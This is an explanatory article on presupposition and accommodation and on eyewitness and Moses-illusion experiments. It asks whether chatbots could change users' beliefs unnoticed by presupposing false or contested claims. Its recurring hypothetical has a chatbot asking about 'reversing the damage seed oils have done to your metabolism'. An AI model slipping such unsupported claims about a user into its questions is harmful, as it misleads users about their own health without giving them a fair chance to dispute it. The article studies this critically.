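# Presupposed content, reduced listener scrutiny and belief change through AI systems

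## What a presupposition is and why it might escape scrutiny

A presupposition is information that an utterance takes for granted, while an assertion is information that it openly puts forward as true. Somebody who says "My dog was barking" presupposes that she has a dog and asserts that it was barking. Philosophers have argued about presuppositions since Gottlob Frege wrote about them in 1892, and linguists took up the subject around 1970. Psychologists followed soon after, using questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that a headlight was broken. They suspected that people check presuppositions less carefully than assertions. If so, this matters for AI chatbots, which answer people's questions and increasingly ask their own.

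### Triggers and the negation test

Some words and constructions bring a presupposition with them whatever the subject of the sentence. Linguists call them triggers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten kinds and describes its list as a small sample. Common triggers include these:

| Trigger | Example | What the example takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the") | The lift in this building is slow. | The building has a lift. |
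| Possessive ("my", "your") | My dog was barking. | The speaker has a dog. |
| Verb of change ("stop", "continue") | China has stopped stockpiling metals. | China used to stockpile metals. |
| Factive verb ("know", "realize", "regret") | Maria realizes that the shop is shut. | The shop is shut. |
| Time clause ("when", "before", "after") | When John arrived home, it started to rain. | John arrived home. |
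| "Again" | Yesterday, Anna scored again. | Anna had scored before. |
| "Too" | Wilma is pregnant, too. | Somebody else is pregnant. |
| Cleft ("it was X who") | It was Harry who solved the problem. | Somebody solved the problem. |

The usual way to find a presupposition is to deny the sentence and see which of the speaker's commitments remain. The encyclopedia's example is "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who says this is committed to there being a knave, to somebody having stolen the tarts, and to the knave having done something illegal. Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" is still committed to the first two, but not to the third. Turning the sentence into a question ("Is it the knave that stole the tarts?") or putting "maybe" or "if" in front of it has the same effect. Schneider, Bade and Janczyk (2020), in *Is Immediate Processing of Presupposition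 Triggers Automatic or Capacity-Limited?*, give an example with "again". A speaker who says "If Anna scored again yesterday, I'd be surprised" does not assert that Anna scored yesterday, but still takes it for granted that she had scored before.

An inference can survive denial without being a presupposition. Listeners can infer from both "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" that the speaker has tried the pie, but not from "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly." So linguists try several versions of a sentence before they call something a presupposition.

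A speaker can also cancel a presupposition, as in "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts; there is no knave here." But the speaker has to do so explicitly, and it works only when the sentence is negated, questioned or hedged. "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave" sounds contradictory. So a presupposition generally stands unless somebody says otherwise.

### A chatbot's question about seed oils

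Suppose a user asks a chatbot about cooking oils, and the chatbot ends its answer by asking, "Would you like tips for reversing the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism?"

The phrase "the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism" is a definite description, so it takes for granted that there is such damage. "Reversing" works like "stop" in that there has to be something to reverse. The user can accept or decline the tips, but neither answer disputes the damage. Even if she declines because she feels perfectly healthy, the claim that her metabolism is damaged goes unchallenged in the conversation. To dispute it, she has to respond with something like "Wait, what damage?" instead of answering the question.

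The asserted version would be "Seed oils have damaged your metabolism. Would you like tips for reversing the damage?" The information and the offer are the same, and "No thanks" would still leave the claim unchallenged. But the claim now has its own sentence, and "No, they haven't" is an ordinary reply to it, whereas that reply would not fit the original question.

Seed oils make a useful example because the claim is contested and many people have half heard it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has described consumers as "unknowingly poisoned" by them, according to NutraIngredients' *Scientists step in to defend seed oils* (2025). The same article covered research linking higher blood levels of linoleic acid, a fat in soybean and corn oil, to lower inflammation and better markers of heart and metabolic health. Critics worry that the body turns linoleic acid into arachidonic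 acid, which can promote inflammation. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, says that only about 0.2% is converted and finds no evidence of increased inflammation in people who eat typical amounts. Critics can cite two papers, from 2013 and 2016, mentioned in Holistic Primary Care's *As Guidelines Shift, a Curious Debate Over Seed Oils Persists*, in which a team led by Christopher Ramsden of the US National Institutes of Health reanalyzed data from the 1960s and '70s on replacing saturated fats. Most of the evidence above favors the oils. But the chatbot's question is about one particular user's metabolism, which none of these studies could address and about which the chatbot may know nothing.

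### Accommodation, and why it is usually honest

Presupposing something new to the listener isn't suspicious in itself, and people do it constantly. Linguists call this an informative presupposition. *Presupposition* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the linguist Florian Schwarz: "I'm sorry I'm late, I had to take my cat to the vet." This is a good excuse even to colleagues who have never heard of the cat. They don't feel tricked, and announcing the cat first in a separate sentence would be tedious.

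Accommodation, a term from the philosopher David Lewis, means that a listener accepts a presupposition that was not already shared so that the conversation can go on. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) compared conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there does not turn three balls into four. In conversation, however, if somebody says something that needs a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence" and what the person said becomes acceptable. Lewis added that this holds other things being equal, "within certain limits", and provided that nobody objects. In *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, von Fintel (2008) describes the adjustment as happening "quietly and without fuss".

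*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) explains why a sensible listener would accept new information that a speaker presupposes, using an example much like the cat. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting, saying, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he expects competent speakers to say "my sister" only when they are treating the sister as common ground, or background that speaker and listener share. He can therefore tell that Alice is treating her sister that way. Since he also assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, he comes to believe that she has one, and the sister then becomes shared background, as Alice took her to be. Alice could foresee this, so it was reasonable for her to talk as she did, and she wasn't pretending. Bob can even reject what Alice tells him ("You don't have to pick her up; she can take a bus") and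 still accept that she has a sister, just as someone can say "no thanks" without challenging the presupposed metabolic damage.

Stalnaker treats presupposing as an attitude that speakers have. People dispute whether language models have attitudes, but little here depends on the answer, because a chatbot's user can start from the wording and what people normally mean by it, as Bob does with Alice.

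The step that matters is Bob's trust in Alice about her own family. He has good reason to believe her, because almost everyone is an authority on whether they have a sister or a cat. The chatbot's sentence has the same grammar, but the user doesn't have the same good reason to believe it, because a chatbot has no comparable authority on a stranger's metabolism. If she doesn't question the presupposed damage, it can't be for Bob's reason, unless she thinks the chatbot knows enough about nutrition to be an authority on her body too.

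Accommodation has limits, as Lewis expected. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, imagine a colleague who apologizes for being late because her camel wouldn't wake up. Most listeners would not readily accept that she has a camel. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron, in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, credit Lewis with the observation that controversial or surprising information is hard to accommodate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that new information can pass as old only when it is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. Sometimes the presupposed content is believable but too important to mention only in passing. Stalnaker borrows from von Fintel the case of a daughter who tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, when he didn't know she was engaged. He can fairly say "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that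 you had a fiancé." It would be odd for him to object in the same way to the move, because that is what she was announcing. Linguists use "Hey, wait a minute" as a test for presuppositions, and it also shows that a listener has to stop the conversation to object to one.

By these rules, people should challenge the presupposition in the seed-oil question. A dietitian probably would, but a user who has vaguely heard that seed oils are bad may not see the claim as controversial, even if nutrition scientists do. Everyday writing also sometimes presupposes important and debatable news. A school's note to parents might read "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to the commencement exercises", where the whole message is the presupposed part, that children cannot come. So the theory allows for people to resist contested presuppositions, but it doesn't settle how often they do.

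### Accepting something without believing it

Stalnaker distinguishes accepting a proposition from believing it. The example of Bob and the sister has so far treated them as the same. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some purpose, such as getting on with a conversation, while believing it means holding it true and continuing to do so afterwards. Stalnaker defines common ground in terms of acceptance, the weaker notion. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

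Stalnaker gives the example of a cocktail party where Alice tells Bob, "The man drinking a martini is a philosopher." Bob knows that the man's cocktail glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because he can see whom she means and the drink doesn't matter. Both of them now treat it as true that the man is drinking a martini, though Bob doesn't believe it.

A user can treat the seed-oil question in this way. She may think the damage claim is nonsense but say "sure" because the tips might be good anyway. She has then accommodated the presupposition without changing her beliefs. If she tells a friend a week later that seed oils have wrecked her metabolism, that suggests she has also come to believe the claim. Kissine and Pantazi argue that if presuppositions require only mutual acceptance, accommodating one need not change what the listener believes. They then ask whether people actually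 keep acceptance and belief separate, which is a question for experiments. Giunta and colleagues call the two alternatives "accepted information or embraced beliefs".

### Focus, and what counts as scrutiny

Presupposition is easy to confuse with the distinction between focus and topic. Most utterances have a focus, the part presented as news, and a topic, which is what that news is about. In "MARY ate all the biscuits", with the stress on Mary, the focus is Mary and the topic is that somebody ate all the biscuits. Presupposed content is usually outside the focus, but it can be inside it. Giunta and colleagues contrast "The Club's President had dinner with JOHN" with "The Club's PRESIDENT had dinner with John". In both, the phrase "the Club's President" triggers the presupposition that the club has a president. In the second, the phrase is in focus, and some linguists think that this weakens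 or even suspends the presupposition.

The Stanford entry gives a sharper example, in which a professor warns a student about what will follow if the teaching assistant discovers that the student's work is plagiarized. If the professor stresses "discovers", the professor seems to know about the plagiarism already and to care only whether the assistant finds out. Stressing "plagiarized" instead leaves open whether the work is plagiarized.

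Content can also be in the background without being presupposed. "Seed oils, which have damaged your metabolism, are in most salad dressings" states the damage as new information, in an aside. If people in an experiment miss a false detail more often in the background than the same detail in the foreground, the reason could be presupposition or simply where the sentence directs attention. To isolate the effect of one, an experiment has to hold the other constant. In the seed-oil question, the damage is both presupposed and in the background, because the offer of tips takes the foreground.

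Scrutiny consists of noticing a claim, checking it against what one knows, and objecting if it fails, and people can do one without the others. The colleagues who hear about the cat may well notice that it is news to them, but they don't check it. Bob notices the claim about the martini, knows that it is wrong and says nothing, so silence is poor evidence that a claim went unnoticed. A user who is irritated with chatbots in general could also call the seed-oil question rubbish without checking anything. Psychologists use a related term, epistemic vigilance, for the checks people apply to what others tell them and to who is telling them. Checking the source can also catch a bad claim, since a listener can distrust a speaker without knowing anything about seed oils.

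### The argument

Linguists who write on persuasion have long thought that presuppositions do more than save time. Giunta and colleagues, drawing on that literature, describe a presupposition as a signal that the content needs no extensive scrutiny. The idea has reached AI research too. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a paper on how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to false presuppositions, holds that presenting content as shared knowledge distracts people from evaluating it. There the model is the listener. With the model as the speaker and a person listening, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

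1. People scrutinize presupposed content less than asserted content.
2. People tend to believe content that escapes their scrutiny.
3. Both of these hold when the speaker is an AI system.
4. AI systems presuppose false or contested things often enough to matter.

So AI systems can change people's beliefs without those people noticing.

Each premise could fail while the others stand, and they call for quite different evidence.

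The claim that people scrutinize presupposed content less is comparative. Testing it requires experiments that present the same false information as either presupposed or asserted, keep the focus the same, and record whether people noticed the error separately from whether they objected. The people tested must also know the truth, or have had a fair chance to learn it, because someone who knows nothing about seed oils will miss an error about them in either version.

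It is hard to test whether people come to believe claims they don't scrutinize. The test has to measure belief after the conversation, when people no longer have a reason to play along out of politeness, and compare them with people who never encountered the claim. The argument also requires that people understand the presupposed content and still not check it. A reader who skims the seed-oil question so lightly that she misses the claim of damage hasn't scrutinized that claim, but she can hardly come to believe it either. The argument does not require presupposed claims to be more persuasive than asserted ones. Its conclusion could still be true if a presupposed claim changed fewer minds than an asserted one, but with fewer people aware of it.

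Nearly everything in the account of accommodation assumes a human speaker who can report on her own life. Extending it to AI requires experiments in which people receive the same sentences from a person and from a chatbot, or believe they do. Users might be warier of the chatbot, or they might assume it knows a lot and has no motive to mislead them.

To find out how often AI systems presuppose false or contested things, researchers have to count cases in real answers and follow-up questions, with a defensible way to decide which presuppositions are false. We can't tell from the count alone whether this happens often enough to matter, because that also depends on how far a single presupposition moves a belief and how many of them a user meets.

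The conclusion's claim that the influence goes "unnoticed" needs separate evidence. Influence on a person's beliefs is covert when the person doesn't recognize it as it happens, and a failure to object doesn't establish that, as the example of Bob and the martini shows. Researchers would have to ask people what they took the chatbot to be telling them and whether they thought it had changed their minds, then compare the answers with how their beliefs had actually changed.

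## Leading questions and eyewitness reports

In the 1970s Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, showed students short films of accidents and asked them questions that took for granted things the films didn't contain. She then counted how many students reported seeing those things. Her experiments show that a presupposed falsehood can appear in people's reports a week later. It is harder to tell whether this happens because people failed to scrutinize the falsehood.

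### "A" and "the"

Around 1915, the psychologist Bernard Muscio showed people moving pictures and tested eight forms of question on them. According to *Eyewitness Testimony* (Loftus, 1975), a report to the US Department of Transportation, he got the most reliable answers by asking whether people had actually seen something, and by avoiding negatives and the word "the".

In a 1975 experiment, Loftus and Zanni tested whether changing "a" to "the" in a question affects what eyewitnesses report. They showed 100 students a short film of a multiple-car accident and then gave them a 22-item questionnaire. Three of the questions asked about things in the film and three about things that weren't in it. Half the students got these six questions with "a", as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half got them with "the", which presupposes that there was a broken headlight. The questions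 were otherwise identical. When the thing wasn't in the film, 15% of the "the" group said they had seen it, compared with 7% of the "a" group.

Students could also answer "don't know", and here the choice between "a" and "the" made a bigger difference. When the thing they were asked about was in the film, 51% of answers to questions with "a" were "don't know", compared with 23% for questions with "the". So "the" made people more willing to commit to an answer.

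The 15% probably leaves out some students who accepted the presupposition. A student who answers "no" to "Did you see the broken headlight?" may mean that there wasn't one, or that there was one and she missed it. In the second case she has still accepted the presupposition, as has someone who answers "no thanks" to the seed-oil question. However, the students answered the loaded question itself, minutes after the film, so some of the 15% may have guessed that whoever wrote "the" knew about a broken headlight, and soon forgotten about it.

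### From one question to a later one

*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments, with 490 students in all, that tested whether the effect lasts. Loftus put the presupposition in one question and measured the answer to another.

The first experiment used a true presupposition. In the film, Car A runs a stop sign and causes a five-car pile-up. Half of the 150 students answered "How fast was Car A going when it ran the stop sign?", and the others estimated Car A's speed when it turned right. At the end of the same questionnaire, 53% of the stop-sign group said they had seen a stop sign for Car A, compared with 35% of the others.

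Since the sign was there, the question might have strengthened a faint memory of it. Loftus also suggested a "construction hypothesis", in which a student pictures the car running the sign to work out its speed, and later reports the sign from that mental picture. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by using a question that presupposes something nonexistent, because there is no memory of it to strengthen.

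Loftus next showed 40 students a video in which eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half were asked "Was the leader of the four demonstrators who entered the classroom a male?" and the other half were asked the same question with "twelve" in place of "four". A week later, Loftus asked how many demonstrators they had seen come in. The "twelve" group's answers averaged 8.85 and the "four" group's averaged 6.40. Two students in each group repeated the number from their question, and excluding them narrowed the difference, with averages of 8.50 and 6.67.

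Loftus concluded that the students weren't just repeating a number. But that narrower gap is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The "twelve" group ended up closer to the truth, but without a group that heard no number, we can't tell how far either number moved people.

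In the third experiment, 75 students watched a film of a car accident and then estimated how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". Another 75 answered the same question without the mention of a barn. The film showed no barn. A week later, 13 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 (2.7%) in the second. Most students in the first group still said they had not seen a barn, but the difference between the groups is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

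However, the question both presupposed a barn and mentioned one. A week later, a student might dimly recall something about a barn and conclude that she must have seen one. If that were the full explanation, any mention of a barn would have the same effect.

### Presupposing something and merely mentioning it

Loftus's fourth experiment addressed this problem, so it matters most for the question of presupposition. The film was shot from inside a car that eventually hits a baby carriage, which a man is pushing. Afterwards, 50 students answered 40 filler questions and five direct questions about things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another 50 answered the same fillers and five questions that presupposed those things. The remaining 50 answered only the fillers. A week later, all 150 answered the five direct questions, and these percentages said yes:

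| Presupposing question | Fillers only | After direct question | After presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you see the children getting on the school bus? | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| At the beginning of the film, was the truck parked beside the car? | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Did another car cross the center line on the country road? | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Did the woman who was pushing the carriage cross into the road? | 26% | 36% | 54% |
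| Did you see a station wagon parked in front of the barn? | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

False reports were about half as common after direct questions as after presupposing ones. This difference was significant, so hearing about an object such as a school bus was not enough to produce the full effect. The smaller difference between the direct group and the group with only fillers was not significant. Taking the averages at face value, mentioning the object accounts for about a third of the rise from 8.4% with only fillers to 29.2% with presupposing questions, and the rest comes from whatever else the presupposing questions did.

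A quarter of the students who had heard nothing about the woman with the carriage still reported seeing her, presumably because they expected a woman to be pushing a baby carriage. The presupposing question also increased reports of her more than reports of any other item, so it may work best on things that people already half expect.

But the experiment doesn't compare presupposing with asserting. "Did you see a school bus?" leaves open whether there was a school bus, whereas "the school bus" conveys that there was one. So the students could have sensibly believed what a well-informed questioner conveyed and not what the questioner only asked about. To show that they checked presupposed content less than asserted content, Loftus would have needed another group that was told outright, "There was a school bus in the film," and none of the four experiments had one.

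### Problems with the comparison

Even as a comparison between presupposing something and mentioning it, the fourth experiment has a weakness, because its questions also differ in content. A student asked whether she saw the children getting on the school bus has to think about children, a bus and somebody boarding it. The direct question is only about the bus and focuses attention on it. Either the extra detail or the shift of attention could explain the result.

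There is some evidence that adding detail makes a question more suggestive. *L'influence des présuppositions sur les témoignages sollicités par questions* (Smith and Raymond-Tremblay, 2017) describes a 2012 experiment by Sharman and Powell about a bank robbery. Asking whether the robber had used a shotgun with a black barrel and a dark brown stock was more suggestive than asking whether he had used a shotgun, though neither question presupposed the gun. "Tell me about the shotgun" was also more suggestive than the plain question, but it was open-ended, while the other two were yes-or-no questions.

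Loftus and Zanni changed only one word, "a" to "the", so differences in detail can't explain their result. But they measured only participants' immediate answers. An experiment that made the same change and asked again a week later would test whether the effect lasts.

The students in the direct group also answered the same five questions twice. A student who circled "no" to the school bus in the first week might circle "no" again from memory or to be consistent. That would lower the direct group's rate of false reports and make presupposition look more powerful than it is. Loftus had worried about the opposite effect, that hearing about the bus once would make people more likely to report it later, and both could have happened. The direct group still had a higher rate than the students who had only filler questions, so the repetition didn't prevent all false reports, but we can't tell how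 many it did prevent.

In a 1996 experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, which Smith and Raymond-Tremblay also describe, some questions presupposed an object that wasn't in the video ("Was the shopping basket near the wardrobe made of bast?") and others only asked whether one was there ("Was there a shopping basket standing in the corridor?"). On a later recognition test, people wrongly picked the presupposed objects more often. Since they were picking out objects, consistency with an earlier "no" is a less obvious explanation. But the basket is near a wardrobe in one question and in a corridor in the other, and only one asks what it's made of, so differences other than the presupposition could still explain the result.

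### "Smashed" and "hit"

The most famous experiment in this line of work is weaker evidence about presupposition. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven films of car accidents and asked, "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", replacing "hit" with another verb for some students. Average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour with "contacted" to 40.8 with "smashed into", and "hit" produced 34.0. In a second experiment, 16 of the 50 students whose question used "smashed" said a week later that they had seen broken glass, although there was none, compared with 7 of 50 for "hit" and 6 of 50 who had not been asked about speed.

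"When they smashed into each other" and "when they hit each other" both presuppose the collision they describe, and they differ only in how violent the verb sounds. "Smashed" would sound just as violent in a plain assertion. None of the questions presupposed broken glass. If the verb had the effect that Loftus and Palmer thought it did, students inferred the glass from a more severe crash. Loftus wrote in 1975 that "smashed" could hardly be called false information, which was why she went on to ask about a barn that did not exist.

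The effect has also been hard to repeat. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people online and found no overall difference in speed estimates, even between "smashed" and "contacted". They list three earlier failures to repeat the effect and several mixed results. Their unplanned analyses suggest that the verb might affect people more if they wrote shorter descriptions of the crash beforehand. They didn't ask about broken glass a week later, so their results don't overturn that finding. Horoiță and Opre (2022), in *False Memories in Online Misinformation Experimental Context*, also found no verb effect in 201 people, though they offered only three speeds to choose from.

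### Attempts to repeat the presupposition effect

None of these failures is direct evidence against the effect of "the" or of presupposing a barn. Researchers have often used presuppositions to give witnesses false details, but as Smith and Raymond-Tremblay complain, few have studied what the presupposition itself contributes.

In Smith and Raymond-Tremblay's own experiment, conducted in French, sixty people watched a video of an attempted robbery and answered questions that presupposed something true, something false or neither. A week later, those who had received a true presupposition made significantly fewer false reports than the comparison group. Those who had received a false one made more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Smith and Raymond-Tremblay suggest that language and culture may affect the result. They may be right, but sixty people are too few to show it,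 because an experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect. At the rates in Loftus's barn experiment, 20 people who heard about the barn would produce three or four false reports, compared with one or none from 20 who didn't.

Davis and Schiffman (1985), in *The influence of the wording of interrogatives on the accuracy of eyewitness recollections*, tested people outside the laboratory. An instructor became disabled after two weeks of teaching, and a replacement asked the students what the first instructor looked like. Some questions used "a" or "an", while others used a possessive that presupposed a feature he didn't have. The students gave more incorrect answers to the possessive questions, as Loftus would predict. They also gave more uncertain answers, whereas in Loftus and Zanni's experiment "the" had made people less likely to say "don't know". Perhaps some of the students sensed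 that something was wrong with the question because they had seen the man for two weeks.

Horoiță and Opre also asked their participants, "Did you see The Stop Sign in the video?", when the video had a yield sign. Only 9% of one group and 7% of the other said yes. Nobody was asked the question with "a" instead of "the", so the figures don't show whether the effect of "the" was replicated.

The effect of presupposition on reports has held up better than the effect of "smashed", but the evidence is limited. Most of the studies with positive results changed other things along with the presupposition, and the French study, which found no significant effect of false presuppositions, was small.

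### Whether the memory changes or only the report

Loftus thought that a false presupposition could alter the memory itself. Suppose a witness sees a hammer, later reads about a screwdriver, and then picks the screwdriver on a test. In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out that this doesn't show that the screwdriver replaced the hammer in her memory. She might never have taken in the hammer, so that the screwdriver filled a gap in her memory, or she might remember both and assume that the experimenter knows better.

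An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people remember the hammer and 60 don't. With no misleading information, the 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver and half get it right, for a total of 70 correct answers. Now suppose that 30 of those 60 have read about the screwdriver and choose it for that reason. The other 30 guess, 15 of them correctly, and the total falls to 55. Accuracy has dropped by 15 points, even though the same 40 people still remember the hammer.

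McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test to a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. In the example, all 60 would again have to guess, and the total number of correct answers would return to 70. If the mention of a screwdriver had erased some people's memory of the hammer, the total would stay lower. They found no difference between misled people and the rest, and concluded that the original memory survives.

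Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that a choice between two objects is too crude a test because so many people get it right by luck. They cited a student thesis by Benzing, who let people spread points over four objects according to how sure they were. Misled people then did worse, even with the screwdriver left out. They also pointed to blended memories. People who saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue tended to pick blue or bluish green from a color wheel. Loftus and her co-authors thought people held these memories with too much conviction to be choosing bluish green as a deliberate compromise.

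They also accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect might come from people who had never taken in the original detail and tended to choose what they had been told, because the effect in Benzing's study was much smaller when the screwdriver wasn't an option. And they granted that an intact memory might always be hidden where no test could reach it.

Forty years later, the misinformation effect still seems to have a mixture of causes. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, showed people a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto, then gave some of them misleading statements from other witnesses. The effect shrank but did not disappear on a four-option betting test, so people's wish to give the expected answer explains only part of it. Blank and Launay (2014) combined 25 studies and found that a warning after the misleading information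 cut the effect to less than half on average, which would be surprising if the original memories had mostly been lost.

Much of this debate matters less for the barn, since there was no original memory of a barn to overwrite. It matters even less for the argument about AI, which is about belief and doesn't need anyone's memory to change. A student who trusts the questionnaire and comes to believe that there was a barn has acquired a false belief from a presupposition, even if her memory is undamaged. It would weaken the argument if she said "yes" just to go along with the experimenter, because she would then have accepted the barn, in the previous section's sense, without believing in it. A week's delay and a fresh questionnaire make this less likely, but they don't rule it out.

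### The misinformation effect today

In the misinformation effect, misleading information received after an event distorts a person's report of it. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, finds a substantial average effect of about 0.74 standard deviations. But results vary so much between studies that there may be several related effects rather than one.

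Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) report in *The history of an idea* that the misinformation effect is stronger when the false detail is repeated, and when it is presented long after the event, perhaps because people are then less able to spot the discrepancy. They also cite evidence that chatbot interviewers can produce false memories. Loftus had reported in 1979 that people resist misinformation that blatantly contradicts what they saw, but this now looks doubtful, because O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, could not reproduce that resistance.

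Not all 480 studies are evidence about presupposition. The early experiments often relied on it, as when Loftus, Miller and Burns asked in 1978 about a car that had stopped "at the stop sign" when the slides showed a yield sign. But researchers have since used written accounts, news coverage and statements from other witnesses, many of which assert the false detail directly. The misinformation effect shows that people can absorb false details after an event, but not that they do so more easily when a sentence takes those details for granted.

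### Nobody recorded what the students noticed

Loftus wrote that presuppositions introduce information "without calling attention to it". She designed her experiments on that assumption and didn't test it, though she may well have been right. In the fourth experiment, she used 40 filler questions to make students less likely to notice the false presuppositions, but she didn't ask whether they noticed them.

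The questionnaires also gave students little chance to object. A student who wondered "What barn?" still had to write down a speed for the sports car. A week later, a "yes" to the question about the barn could come from a student who had never thought about it, or from one who had noticed it, couldn't remember a barn and decided that the questionnaire must be right. The second student scrutinized the claim at least a little and still accepted it. A "no" is equally ambiguous, since it could come from a student who caught the error or from one who read too quickly to notice the barn.

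Many students may also have had little to check the questions against. In the first experiment, 65% of those who hadn't heard about the stop sign failed to report it, even though it was there. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), who tested whether a suspect source weakens the effect, noted that nobody would expect people to accept a presupposition they already know is false. They were more interested in cases where the listener can't confirm it either way. A user who has vaguely heard that seed oils are bad is in a similar position, but such cases are a poor test of scrutiny because the listener has little to check the claim against.

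Giunta and colleagues (2025) measured whether people spotted presupposed mistakes at the time. They found that putting a presupposition in focus could change what people remembered without changing how often they spotted the mistake.

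## Noticing false information when it is presupposed

Loftus didn't record whether her students noticed the false details, but other psychologists did measure noticing. They gave people sentences containing an error, usually told them to watch for errors, and counted how many they missed. People miss surprisingly many, and they miss more when the error is in a part of the sentence that seems to be background. Researchers took much longer to test whether presupposition itself is the cause, because the early experiments varied presupposition and focus together.

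### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first documented in 1981. The question presupposes that Moses took animals on the Ark, so people only have to supply the number.

Erickson and Mattson warned students that some questions would contain wrong names. The students read each question aloud so that they couldn't skip the name. To check that they knew the right answers, they were later asked questions such as who had taken the animals on the ark. They still missed the error 52.3% of the time on average across four trick questions, according to a table of such experiments in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002).

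Some of those students may have noticed "Moses", worked out that the questioner meant Noah, and answered anyway, as Bob let the martini pass. But people also miss these errors when their task is to find them. In a 1997 experiment that Büttner lists, van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans asked people to decide whether each question was accurately phrased. They missed 32.9% of the errors when told to give speed and accuracy equal weight, and 18.3% when told to put accuracy first. So people can check more carefully if they try, but they still miss some errors.

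Readers also often miss presupposed errors in longer texts. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) describes an earlier experiment by Baker in which students read a passage about what Ronald Reagan used to do "as governor of Montana". Most of them knew that Reagan had been governor of California, but only 24% noticed a problem when Baker asked them to underline anything hard to understand. When she warned them that some facts would conflict with what they knew, 51% noticed.

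The illusion works only when the wrong name is close to the right one. Nobody missed the error in the ark question when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. This limits what we can learn about false beliefs from the illusion. A student who answers "two" may have read "Moses" as "Noah", and she is unlikely to leave the laboratory thinking that Moses sailed the ark. A reader who accepts the claim that seed oils have damaged someone's metabolism isn't making this kind of slip, because there is no obviously correct word that they could substitute without noticing.

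Linguists have nevertheless used the illusion as evidence about presupposition. Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, argues that it occurs because the question presupposes Moses's role. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it without comparing the questions with statements that assert the same error. Giunta and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Lombardi Vallauri, make the same criticism.

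Erickson and Mattson ran a second experiment that seems to compare presupposed errors with asserted ones. They turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether each was true or false. People missed 26.5% of the errors, about half as many as with the questions. The statement asserts that Moses took the animals, where the question presupposed it, but this may not explain the difference because the task also changed. Judging whether a statement is true involves looking for mistakes, whereas people answering "how many" are looking for a number.

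Erickson and Mattson concluded instead that the illusion couldn't come from the question's focus on the number of animals, since it also occurred with statements. Baker and Wagner objected that statements have a focus too. Readers often treat what comes early in a sentence as already known, so they may still have checked the number but not the name "Moses".

### Moving the error within a sentence

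A better comparison keeps the task the same and moves the error between the presupposed part of a sentence and the new information. Hornby (1974), in *Surface structure and presupposition*, did this with cleft sentences such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle," which presupposes that somebody is riding the bicycle and presents the girl as the new information. People heard a sentence, saw a picture for a fraction of a second and judged whether the two matched. They made more mistakes when the picture contradicted the presupposed part (a girl on a scooter) than when it contradicted the new information (a boy on a bicycle). In a second experiment, Hornby found that combining several grammatical features made the presupposition stronger.

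The brief exposure makes this result hard to interpret. As Baker and Wagner point out, people had so little time that they probably looked for the girl first and often didn't take in what she was riding. They may have missed the scooter because they didn't see it properly, rather than because they saw it and failed to check it against the sentence.

Brédart and Modolo (1988) removed this problem by printing each sentence on a sheet of paper and testing people's general knowledge. In English, their French sentences would be "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark." People missed 9.2% of the errors when the wrong name was in the "it was" phrase, and 34.1% when something else was. Like Erickson and Mattson, they checked that people knew the correct facts.

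Baker and Wagner used subordinate clauses instead. They wrote pairs of statements on the same topic, one true and one false, and asked 28 students to rate how sure they were that each statement was true or false. They kept the pairs that students judged correctly with the most confidence, joined each pair into a single sentence, and played the sentences to another 32 students, who answered "true" or "false". On average the students caught 16.00 of 18 errors in main clauses and 14.59 of 18 in subordinate clauses.

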